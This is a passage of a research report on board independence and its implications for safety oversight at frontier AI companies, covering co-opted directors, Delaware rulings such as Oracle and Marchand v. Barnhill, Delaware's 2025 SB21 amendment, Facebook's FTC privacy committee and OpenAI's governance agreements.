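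Stricter rules for boards can also make top executives less independent of the chief executive. In *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, Kim and Lu (2016) studied companies that regulation had forced to make their boards more independent. Chief executives at these companies ended up with closer ties to the other top executives, partly through new appointments. This did not happen where the chief executive's social ties to independent directors increased instead, so chief executives seem to have treated loyal executives as a substitute for friendly directors. Where outsiders found information about the company hard to get, closer ties among executives were associated with better operating performance. But an independent board may then hear only from executives who are loyal to the chief executive.

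### What carries over to AI companies

The co-option formula is nearly useless at a company whose founder has always run it, because every outside director joined after she took office and so counts as co-opted. Coles and colleagues' better measure, the share of independent directors who predate the chief executive, is always zero at such a company. A founder who recruits a critic gets the same score as one who recruits a close friend. The formula becomes informative only after the chief executive changes.

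The co-option measure can also mislead when someone other than the chief executive chooses the directors. A director elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust counts as co-opted if he joined after the chief executive took office, even if the chief executive had no say in the choice. For AI companies, it is therefore more useful to ask who proposed each director, who could have blocked the appointment and who can remove the director. The older measure of the chief executive's involvement may also come back into use, since controlled companies are exempt from the rule on independent nominating committees.

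The evidence on social ties applies better to AI companies, because such ties are also common in AI safety. Fracassi and Tate's categories would cover people who had worked at the same lab or served on the same nonprofit board, but would miss ties through common funders or shared housing. The method of *Hiring Cheerleaders* is also easy to adapt, because many AI researchers have published their views on particular labs. Researchers could check whether the experts who join a lab's board had written more favorably about its safety work than equally qualified people who were never asked to join.

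The sizes of these effects should not be applied to frontier AI labs. The average company in Coles and colleagues' sample had about ten directors and a chief executive who had served eight years. An unlisted company has no daily share price against which to judge whether its board reacts to bad results. There are also too few frontier labs for this kind of statistical study, so an unusual board at one of them could result from a single person's preferences.

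A bigger gap is that these studies measure pay, dismissals, investment and shareholder value, not harm to other people. A board that responds strongly to poor returns might put more pressure on a chief executive to release a model early. Loyal directors could protect her from that pressure if she wanted to wait, but they would protect her just as well if she wanted to release a model that worried her own safety staff. With a co-opted board, safety therefore depends a great deal on how cautious the chief executive is.

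## Studies of what independent directors know, say and change

An independent director can restrain an incautious chief executive only if the director learns of a problem in time and is willing to raise it. Researchers have tested this at ordinary companies, using natural experiments or boardroom records. Most measured benefits to shareholders, but some studies of banks and workplaces are more directly relevant to safety.

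### What investors lose when a director dies

When a director dies suddenly, the change in the company's share price suggests how much investors thought the director was worth. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, used this method to study American companies from 1994 to 2007. An early draft, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen's *The Value of Independent Directors* (2008), describes how they searched more than 5,000 newspaper articles and 2,000 company filings for deaths that investors had not expected. They included deaths from heart attacks, strokes and accidents, but left out those from cancer, complications of surgery and other causes that might have given investors some warning.

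The final sample had 229 sudden deaths, including 108 of independent directors, according to a summary by HKUST (2011), a university in Hong Kong. Share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died, or about $35 million for a company of average size in the sample. The fall was larger if the director had chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the swing vote. In the draft, prices did not react significantly to the deaths of insiders or of outsiders with ties to the company.

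Investors valued co-opted directors much less. The share price reaction was 1.8 percentage points higher if the director had joined under the current chief executive, a difference larger than the average fall. This fits Fracassi and Tate's finding that companies gained value after directors with ties to the chief executive left. Each additional year of service made the reaction 0.16 percentage points less negative. Investors apparently thought directors lost more in independence over the years than they gained in knowledge of the company.

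Independent directors might also be valuable because they are able people, whatever their ties. To separate the effect of independence from that of ability, Nguyen and Nielsen looked at 30 directors who were independent on some boards and insiders on others, as the blog post *Rah Firm Board Outsiders* describes. In this comparison, independence itself seemed to be worth about 5% of the share price. That estimate is surprisingly large and based on very few people, so it is better evidence that independence adds value than of how much it adds.

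Not every independent director seems to matter this much. *Powerful Independent Directors* found that share prices fell significantly only when the independent director who died suddenly was well connected among other directors and executives. The paper suggests that well-connected directors have better access to information and more credibility when they challenge a manager.

A director's death can also change how the chief executive behaves. McKnight's Senior Living reports on research into 296 deaths of independent directors between 2002 and 2012. Companies made almost 4% fewer acquisitions afterwards, perhaps because the deaths reminded chief executives of their own mortality. Some of the fall in share prices may therefore not be caused by lost oversight.

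### Outsiders help only where they can learn about the company

After the energy company Enron collapsed, the reforms of 2002 required more independent directors. Tung (2011) points out in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* that eleven of Enron's fourteen directors were already independent. He adds that earlier research had found no solid evidence that independent directors made companies more valuable.

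In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used the new rules to find out where outside directors help. One rule, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, allowed only independent directors on a company's audit committee. In a 2007 draft, they reported that 36% of companies fell short of this standard in 2000. By 2005, these companies had raised the independent share of their boards by about 11 percentage points more than other companies had, mostly because of the law rather than their earlier results.

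The researchers assumed that a company was harder for an outsider to learn about if few financial analysts followed it, if the analysts' profit forecasts were far off, or if those forecasts differed widely.

Adding outside directors had no clear effect on profits on average, but results improved at companies where outsiders could easily get information and worsened where they couldn't. In the draft, increasing outsiders' share of the board by ten percentage points, or one seat in ten, raised the return on assets by 2.9 points at the most transparent companies and lowered it by 3.9 points at the most opaque ones. The law also changed accounting and disclosure at the same time, which may have hurt opaque companies most. The average return was only about 15%, so these effects seem too large for a single seat, and the pattern is more believable than the exact figures.

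One explanation, from the friendly-board model, is that managers share less information with a stricter board. A simpler one is that directors who don't understand a business make worse decisions about it. The study's results are consistent with both, and in either case directors need good information for their independence to be useful.

Nguyen and Nielsen found independent directors valuable on average, but they mostly studied directors whom companies had chosen freely. Duchin and colleagues studied directors whom companies had to add. A company that picks an outsider voluntarily probably has more use for one, which would explain why the two results differ.

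Analysts' forecasts are a poor guide to how much a director can learn about safety, because analysts might predict an AI company's revenue accurately while knowing nothing about what its unreleased models can do. How easily a safety-focused director can become informed depends more on access to test results and to the staff who ran the tests.

The lack of an average effect on profits is also weak evidence about outside directors' effect on safety. Directors who prevented serious accidents at some expense could leave profits unchanged or even reduce them, so they would look useless or harmful in a study that measured only profits.

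### What board minutes reveal

Few researchers have been able to observe directors at work. For *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained full minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes recorded what everyone present said at 402 board and committee meetings between 2007 and 2009, covering one year for each company.

Boards opposed management in about one in forty decisions, rejecting its proposal outright in 0.9% and partly in another 1.5%. Management offered them more than one option in only 1% of cases. Boards opposed management less often on business matters (1%) than on personnel and benefits (4.5%), perhaps because a director can judge a pay package without knowing much about the company's products. Releasing an AI model is a business decision that requires a lot of technical knowledge, so directors may find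 it particularly hard to oppose.

These figures help interpret a run of unanimous votes. A board with a 2.5% chance of opposing management on each decision would still have a 36% chance of approving forty in a row. A safety committee that has approved every release so far may therefore be no more compliant than an ordinary board, though an ordinary board is a low standard for a body with a safety mandate.

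Directors were more active before the vote. They asked for further information on 8% of issues, ranging from 1% at one company to 21% at another, and proposed changes or new steps on about 8%. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or voted against management. Directors who had argued against a proposal often voted with the majority, so voting records alone would miss much of their influence.

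At two of the companies, the boards approved expensive early retirement plans proposed by management, but they scrutinized them very differently. One board accepted a single total without asking which costs it included. The other received a detailed breakdown, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead, and waited until its next meeting to approve the plan.

Pressure from a chief executive could also end a dispute. Two boards thought their companies' proposed budgets were far too high. One made its chief executive rewrite the budget with large cuts. The other gave way after its chief executive said the board's interference verged on a vote of no confidence.

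In one case, a chief executive who was good at launching projects but poor at daily management stopped reporting operational figures to the board when they got too bad. The directors eventually decided he was the wrong person for the job, and some told him so. He found another post, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. At least two of the four chief executives who left these companies did so under similar pressure, although their departures may have looked voluntary.

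Government ministers appointed most of these directors, and the chief executive could not sit on the board. The directors still rarely voted against management, so fear of losing a seat can't be the only reason directors defer. Having a separate body appoint directors, as Anthropic has done for its Class T directors, may remove one source of pressure without leading to many objections.

The study covers only eleven companies from one small country, so its findings may not apply elsewhere. Their directors earned only $185 to $350 per meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors to be more active. The minutes also leave out private conversations, in which a chief executive might drop a proposal that the directors disliked.

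### Who votes against management in China

Since 2004, China's securities regulator has required listed companies to disclose how each independent director votes. If a director opposes a proposal or abstains, the company must publish the director's name and reasons. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained.

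Independent directors cast dissenting votes at only about 0.6% of board meetings, and 94% of them never cast one. About two-thirds of the proposals that drew dissent had just one dissenter. Jiang and colleagues suggest that China's culture of consensus may contribute to the rarity of dissent. Publicity may also discourage it, because a public objection harms management more than one that stays in the minutes.

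The researchers compared directors who had voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not explain who dissented. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, perhaps because a fraud would threaten their careers. People who ran other companies were the least likely. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders dissented less often, while those with more press coverage or more seats on other boards dissented more often.

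Chinese directors can serve at most two three-year terms at a company. Directors voting on these disputed proposals dissented 34% of the time on average, and those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second. Experience in the industry did not explain the gap. More likely, directors in their second term no longer needed management's support for reappointment, which fits Warther's model. Long service made American directors less valuable to investors, but most of them faced no term limit. A fixed final term may let directors gain experience without having to please anyone to keep their seats.

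Companies reappointed 44.6% of directors who dissented, compared with 55.6% of other directors, and 10.7% of dissenters left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of the rest. But over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board. When regulators punished a company, having dissented lowered a director's estimated chance of a penalty from about 44% to 31%.

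*Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found that Chinese directors who formally criticised management tended to lose more directorships, and that their reputation for vigilance did not benefit them in the long run. It suggests, as one possible explanation, that companies prefer lax directors. The two studies disagree about the rewards of dissent, but both found that it puts directors' seats at risk.

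Dissenting directors failed to stop 92% of the proposals they opposed. Their objections mattered mostly because people outside the company heard about them. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% around the announcement, newspapers wrote more about the company and banks lent it less. The regulator almost always opened an investigation. Some directors may have objected because they already expected trouble with the regulator, but their votes still gave investors new information.

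This effect depends on disclosure. At a company that keeps board votes private, a director who is outvoted on safety may achieve little unless she can tell a regulator or another outside body.

Other directors resign instead of objecting. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* that after outside directors left unexpectedly, companies performed worse and were more likely to correct their accounts or face securities fraud lawsuits. They argue that directors leave when they expect bad news, to protect their reputation or avoid extra work. A resignation may warn outsiders that something is wrong, but it also removes a director who might have noticed the problem.

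### Expertise and time

Independent directors who understand the industry seem to be better monitors. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found less manipulation of reported profits where independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee. Chief executives also received less excess pay where such directors made up more of the pay committee. These findings indirectly support putting experts in AI risk on a safety committee. But experts still disagree about what makes a powerful AI model safe enough to release, while accounts and pay have familiar standards.

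Directors also need time. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, studied boards on which most independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees. These boards monitored pay, accounts and the chief executive's performance better, but gave weaker strategic advice. That trade-off might be acceptable for a safety committee.

Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2015) found that committees' share of board activity rose from 36% to 47% after the reforms of 2002, with no apparent gain in company value. Like Duchin and colleagues' average result, this finding doesn't rule out benefits to people other than shareholders.

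### Risk management at banks

At banks, as at AI companies, a strategy can be profitable for years before it causes a very large loss. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), Ellul and Yerramilli examined how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk management. They combined their findings into an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk managers were.

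In a later version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found that banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower "tail risk" (the danger of rare but very large losses) during it. These banks also earned more and had better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year predicted lower tail risk and higher returns on assets the next year.

A cautious bank might both hire strong risk managers and avoid dangerous loans, so the risk managers would deserve less credit for the bank's lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 analysis partly addressed this problem by following the same banks over time and controlling for size, profitability, governance and executive pay. But it could not fully rule out that a bank's leaders became more cautious and strengthened risk management for the same reason.

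This is the most encouraging evidence for internal safety oversight, because it concerns rare disasters and the benefits appeared when one occurred. However, the index rates a bank's whole risk management organisation, so it does not show what a board committee could achieve without capable staff. The study also measured losses to the banks themselves, which their owners had good reason to prevent.

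### Workplace injuries

Studies of workplace injuries measure physical harm directly. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that companies affected by a shift towards more independent boards spent more on safety relative to their assets and sales, and more often tied the chief executive's pay to safety targets. Their injury rates fell by 9% to 10% of the sample average, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*.

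Stricter oversight could have raised or lowered injuries, Legal Dive explains, because managers who neglect shareholders' interests might spend too much or too little on safety. The researchers argue that managers had been spending too little. Independent directors corrected this because their careers depended more on shareholders than on management.

If that explanation is right, the directors improved safety because that benefited shareholders. Injuries bring bad publicity and trouble with regulators, so preventing them can pay for itself. These directors would have less reason to insist on safety spending that cost shareholders more than it saved them. A legal duty to put safety first, like the one at OpenAI Group, is meant to cover that case.

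The effect was smaller at workplaces that faced strong competition or had strong unions. The researchers conclude that competition and unions already discourage companies from neglecting safety, so independent directors have less to correct. But competition might also make it harder for directors to spend money on safety. That explanation would be more worrying for frontier AI, where companies are racing to release better models.

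A board's make-up may matter as well as its independence. *From the Boardroom to the Jobsite*, a study of 266 American companies from 2002 to 2011, found that workplaces were safer at companies with more women on their boards. The Mendoza School of Business says this may be because female directors tend to consider more stakeholders and take fewer risks. The link was stronger when women had influential positions such as committee seats, according to a 2025 summary by the accountants' society NYSSCPA. Companies that already cared about safety may also have appointed more women, so the directors may not have caused the difference.

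Little is known about how a board's attention turns into fewer accidents. Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, reviewed the field and found a "total lack of research" on the basic mechanics. Interviews with directors and chief executives, described by Newswise, found that some boards took up safety only because rules required it, while others pursued it for strategic or moral reasons.

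Martin (2026) argues that safety programmes rely too much on counts of past injuries, which do little to prevent deaths. Preventable workplace accidents killed 2.9 of every 100,000 American workers in 2013 and 3 of every 100,000 in 2023, despite a decade of effort. A board that watches only total injuries may miss the few hazards that could kill someone. An AI safety committee could make the same mistake if it tracked the number of minor incidents, because that number might fall while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

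## Legal tests of independence

Most statistical studies of boards count directors as independent if they meet a stock exchange's rules. Those rules are a checklist, and a director who passes counts as independent for every decision. Delaware judges instead consider whether a director could be impartial about a particular matter, and they have given weight to ties that the checklist leaves out. Since 2025, a Delaware statute has given the checklist more influence in court.

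### Stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange's rulebook, NYSE (2026), requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The board must decide that each of them has no "material relationship" with the company. Some ties rule a director out automatically, including

- a job at the company in the past three years, or an immediate family member who was an executive officer there in that time;
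- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve months of the past three years, apart from directors' fees and some deferred pay;
- certain links to the company's auditor; and
- a current job at a business that paid the company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue in a year, whichever is greater.

"Immediate family" covers in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, so a director who lives with one of the company's executives fails the test. Cousins, close friends, former teachers and former housemates don't count.

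The payment limit grows with the size of the director's employer. A bank with $20 billion in revenue could spend up to $400 million a year on an AI company's products without automatically disqualifying its chief executive as an independent director of that company. The AI company's board would still have to consider whether the relationship was material, but the directors would be judging a colleague.

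Nasdaq's definition similarly excludes executives, employees and anyone whose relationship with the company would, in the board's opinion, interfere with independent judgment. The two exchanges differ on donations to charities that directors run. The NYSE requires companies to disclose large donations but doesn't automatically disqualify the director. Nasdaq disqualifies a director who is an executive of a charity if the company's payments to the charity exceed $200,000 or 5% of the charity's revenue, whichever is greater. This difference could matter for a director who runs an AI safety nonprofit with money from the company.

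The NYSE also does not disqualify a director solely for owning shares, even a large stake, because it says its concern is independence from management. This makes sense if the director's job is to protect shareholders, but less sense if the job is to hold back a profitable model.

### What a controlled company may skip

Under NYSE rules, a listed company is a "controlled company" if one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and pay committees. Nasdaq has a similar exemption, and companies may decline to use either one. If a company uses the exemption, a founder with voting control may sit on the committee that picks directors, or there may be no such committee. According to its 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic is a controlled company because its co-founders'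 joint company holds just over half of the general shareholder vote.

The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which must still have at least three members, all independent. The exchanges protect the accuracy of the accounts even when a founder controls the company, but they have no equivalent rule for safety.

An independent nominating committee would have limited power over a founder who could vote down its candidates. Even at ordinary companies, the committee does not choose every director. If a contract or other legal obligation gives an outside party the right to nominate directors, the NYSE does not require those nominations to go through the committee.

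### Oracle and the Stanford professors

*In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (Strine, 2003) clearly illustrates Delaware's case-by-case test. Leo Strine, a judge on the state's Court of Chancery, had to decide whether two professors could impartially investigate their fellow directors at the software company Oracle.

In January 2001, four Oracle directors sold stock at about $30 a share or more. Larry Ellison, the chief executive and largest shareholder, sold over $894 million worth, which was 2% of his holding. On March 1, Oracle announced earnings of 10 cents a share for the quarter instead of the 12 cents it had forecast, and the share price fell 21% in a day, to $16.88. Shareholders sued on Oracle's behalf, alleging that the four had traded on inside information.

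Such a claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. If too many directors have a conflict of interest, the board can give the decision to a special litigation committee, which must prove its independence. For its committee, Oracle picked two directors who had joined the board after the trades. Hector Garcia-Molina chaired Stanford University's computer science department, and Joseph Grundfest was a Stanford law professor and a former commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and their 1,110-page report recommended dropping the case.

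The report mentioned a few links between the accused directors and Stanford. The shareholders' lawyers then found many more:

- Michael Boskin, one of the four, was a Stanford economics professor who had taught Grundfest. Both men sat on the steering committee of the same Stanford research institute.
- Donald Lucas had given Stanford $4.1 million, and a family foundation he chaired had given $11.7 million. He also chaired the research institute's advisory board, and its conference center bore his name.
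- Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford. Around the time Oracle was recruiting the two professors, he was also considering a much larger gift, for which Stanford had proposed a budget of $170 million.

Lucas, with Boskin's help, had recruited both professors to Oracle's board.

The committee argued that its members were independent unless one of the accused "dominated and controlled" them. Both members had tenure, neither raised funds for Stanford, and none of the accused could take away their jobs. Strine agreed that nobody dominated them but rejected the test. He reasoned that two wealthy, strong-willed brothers might not dominate each other, but no sensible person would let one investigate the other. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote. Courts had to consider whether a director was, for any substantial reason, unable to decide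 with only the company's interests in mind, and could not assume that directors were "persons of unusual social bravery."

Strine thought Grundfest would have had the relationship with his old teacher on his mind, whether it made him more lenient or, to avoid looking biased, harsher. Strine found that risk unacceptable and let the lawsuit continue, though he did not accuse either professor of bad faith.

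The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. The committee had to prove its own independence, whereas in most disputes shareholders must provide facts that cast doubt on a director's independence. Dallum (2009), in a law review article on the case, notes that courts rarely reject such a committee's request to end a suit. Strine also thought directors would find it harder to have their company sue a colleague than to reject a colleague's proposal. By that reasoning, ties that disqualified a director from investigating a chief executive might not disqualify them from voting on the executive's plan to release an AI model.

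The professors may also have been right about the trades. In 2004 Strine himself ruled for the defendants without a trial because the shareholders lacked evidence for their claims.

Strine admitted that Delaware courts had been inconsistent about friendship. The state's Supreme Court later held, in a case about Martha Stewart's company, that ordinary friendship was not enough to cast doubt on a director's independence. KMK Law's *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Friendly Directors’ Independence* describes a case where the court did find enough to cast doubt, because the director had been close friends with the interested party for over fifty years and had his main job at a company over which that friend had substantial influence.

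A later dispute at Oracle had a different outcome. After Oracle bought NetSuite, a company in which Ellison also had a large stake, shareholders alleged that he had made Oracle overpay. According to the Delaware Supreme Court, the trial judge concluded that a special committee had negotiated the purchase free of Ellison's influence. The judge based that conclusion on how the committee had behaved, so it is better evidence of actual independence than a list of ties. But reaching it took more than five years of litigation and a ten-day trial.

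### Blue Bell and the missing safety reports

Strine, by then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, wrote its unanimous opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The case concerned Blue Bell, a large ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015. The outbreak killed three people, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell recalled everything it made, stopped production at all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers.

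A shareholder sued the directors and the chief executive, Paul Kruse. To go ahead without the board's consent, the shareholder had to give reasons to doubt that a majority of directors could decide impartially whether to sue. According to StudyBuddy Pro's student summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the lower court found that seven of the fifteen directors were not independent of Kruse. One more would make a majority, so the outcome depended on whether another director, W.J. Rankin, was independent.

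Rankin owed his career to the Kruse family. He started as an administrative assistant to Paul Kruse's father, rose to chief financial officer over 28 years and joined the board with the family's support. The family had also led a fundraising campaign that resulted in a local college naming a building after him.

The lower court considered Rankin independent partly because he had once voted to separate the roles of chairman and chief executive, which would have reduced Kruse's power. The Supreme Court gave that vote little weight. The insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer explains that the court considered a decision to sue someone more important than an ordinary board vote and materially different from it. A few past objections to a founder's plans are therefore weak evidence that a director would oppose the founder when the founder has far more to lose.

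The other half of the ruling dealt with oversight. Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, Delaware directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and compliance risks to the board. Failing to try breaches their duty of loyalty rather than being simple carelessness, so directors can be personally liable.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Blue Bell's managers received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, and supposedly none reached the board, according to VanHofwegen. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no procedure requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, according to JD Supra's *Blue Bell Failures of Role of the Board*. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes that the board met monthly and heard about the company's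 operations, but that its minutes contained little about food safety.

The lower court had dismissed this claim too. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), it thought the shareholder was complaining that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, not that there were none. The Supreme Court disagreed because those controls belonged to management. Complying with some food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring the safety of the company's only product.

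The decision revived the lawsuit without deciding whether the directors were liable. They later settled for $60 million. Blue Bell had to pay $17.25 million in criminal penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Blue Bell Creameries Ordered to Pay $17.25 Million in Criminal Penalties*.

*Marchand* gives directors of an AI company a personal reason to insist on safety reports, which helps with the information asymmetry in Adams and Ferreira's model. But the standard is low. *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) attributes the result mainly to the lack of written procedures and of any safety discussion in the minutes, so a committee that met every quarter and kept good minutes would probably meet the standard even if it never blocked a release. A *Marchand* claim is also strongest where a company has broken the law,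 and a dangerous AI model may not be illegal.

### Delaware's 2025 amendment

Critics of Delaware's courts complained that companies could not predict which directors a judge would accept as independent. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) mentions particular concern over the Match Group decision, which exposed more deals with controlling shareholders to close judicial review. State officials also feared that companies would register elsewhere. In March 2025, the legislature responded with Senate Bill 21.

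Delaware law protects certain deals in which directors or a controlling shareholder have a conflict of interest. Most deals with a controlling shareholder are protected if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or a vote of the other shareholders approves them (Skadden, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026). A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals.

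Courts must now presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a deal if he is not a party to it and the board has determined that he meets the exchange's independence rules. For a deal with a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply those criteria to the director's ties to that shareholder. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. The fact that an interested person nominated or elected the director does not, by itself, count as evidence against him.

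Strine had described the exchanges' definitions as blanket labels applied without regard to the decision at issue. Senate Bill 21 makes those definitions the starting point for judging independence. Judges can still consider social ties, but a shareholder may need detailed facts about those ties before getting the evidence that would reveal them. In the Oracle case, most of the Stanford ties came out only because the court had allowed the shareholders' lawyers to question witnesses and obtain documents.

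The same law narrowed the company records that shareholders can usually inspect before suing. They can still see board minutes and directors' independence questionnaires, but emails will be harder to get. The change should therefore be less of an obstacle to a case like *Marchand*, which relied on what the minutes left out, than to a case about directors' friendships.

Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged the law under Delaware's constitution, arguing that it took away the Court of Chancery's traditional powers and extinguished claims that had already arisen. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*. Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections* concludes that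 minority shareholders now have "a much steeper hill to climb." The court ruled only on the law's validity, so judges still have to work out which facts are substantial enough to overcome the presumption.

Senate Bill 21 has little direct effect on a decision to release an AI model, because such a decision is not usually a deal with a controlling shareholder. It matters more for an AI company's dealings with its founder's other businesses. The bill's presumption that a director is independent covers only listed companies, so it does not apply when a private company finds its own director independent.

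### Directors who depend on a controlling shareholder

Delaware courts have long held that a director isn't compromised merely because a controlling shareholder chose him, since that is how directors of controlled companies usually join the board. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue that this overlooks the directors' incentives. Because a controlling shareholder can decide who joins the board and who stays, directors who want to keep their seats have reason to go along with the controller and little reason to protect other investors, even if they have no other ties to the controller.

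Bebchuk and Hamdani propose that public investors should have a say in electing or keeping some of the independent directors. These "enhanced-independence" directors would have a central role where the controlling shareholder's interests conflict with those of other shareholders, such as when the company buys another of the controller's businesses. The controller would still run the company in other respects. Italy and Israel already give minority shareholders some power over board seats.

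One objection is that founders need control to pursue plans that other people doubt. Hamdani himself defended such control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), written with Zohar Goshen. Limiting the new directors' role to conflicts of interest partly answers this objection. Another objection is that directors already have reputations to protect and may face lawsuits, but Bebchuk and Hamdani consider these pressures too weak.

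Da Lin's *Beyond Beholden* (2019) suggests that their proposal may not go far enough. A controlling shareholder can reward a cooperative director with later positions at other companies, so a director whose seat is safe may still want to please the controller. Dissent was rare on the government-appointed Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, which also suggests that a secure seat is not enough.

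Better evidence supports giving minority shareholders a direct veto. Jesse Fried, Ehud Kamar and Yishay Yafeh studied a 2011 Israeli reform that let these shareholders block pay packages for controlling shareholders and their relatives. Pay fell, and some of the controlling shareholders and relatives affected quit or worked for nothing. However, outsiders can judge a pay package much more easily than the safety of an AI model.

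The proposal would also need changes before it could help with safety. Public investors, like the founder, profit from a successful release, so directors who answered to them might push for speed. A founder who wants to release a risky model usually has no conflict with other shareholders, so the new directors would have no special role in the decision. These directors' seats would need to depend on a body that represented the people at risk.

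### Facebook's privacy committee

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a related approach at Facebook, now Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes. In July 2019 it announced a settlement over the company's handling of users' data, which required Facebook to pay a $5 billion penalty and create a board committee on privacy. A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, and its terms run for 20 years.

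The privacy committee's members had to be independent, and an independent nominating committee had to choose them. Removing a member required a supermajority, so Zuckerberg could not do it alone. The FTC also gave the committee its own sources of information. An outside assessor reported to it directly. Facebook needed the committee's approval to appoint privacy compliance officers, and only the committee could remove them. Zuckerberg had to certify personally every quarter that the company was complying, and a false certification could expose him to penalties.

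These terms gave members some protection if they annoyed the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and meant they didn't depend entirely on him for information. But his votes still decided the annual election of the board. The committee oversaw a privacy programme and had no general power to change a business that earned its money from users' data. Two of the five commissioners opposed the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's structure and financial incentives essentially unchanged.

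The public evidence on results is limited and not very encouraging. In May 2023 the FTC said that the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. It accused Meta of violating the order and proposed stricter terms, which Meta contested. Some of the alleged violations dated from before the committee existed, so they reveal little about its work. The independent reporting seems to have worked to some extent, since it brought faults to light. But the committee's deliberations are private, so outsiders can't tell whether its members ever overruled management or how hard they pressed for fixes.

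## Governing documents: OpenAI

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, whereas Facebook's privacy committee worked under a founder who could outvote every other shareholder. Two agreements from October 2025 set most of the rules: a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), and a Statement of No Objection from Delaware's attorney general. They give safety a stronger legal position than it has at an ordinary company. But much depends on the Foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the board of OpenAI Group.

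### How the agreements came about

From 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit directly managed a for-profit subsidiary. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this control. Under the proposal, a new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

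OpenAI's new structure lies between the old one and the original proposal. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors of the business and a veto over safety decisions, but it no longer manages everything else. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit also lost the right to govern artificial general intelligence, which the old structure had reserved for it. The group still considers the outcome much better than the original proposal.

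### Who appoints whom

The Foundation's board fills its own seats, so no outsider can vote a Foundation director out. The California memorandum has no rule about who may take part in choosing new directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on this board and may therefore be able to help choose the directors who oversee him.

The Foundation holds a special class of shares in OpenAI Group, called Class N stock. As long as it does, only the Foundation's board can appoint the Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to

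- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, other shares that vote in director elections; or
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock.

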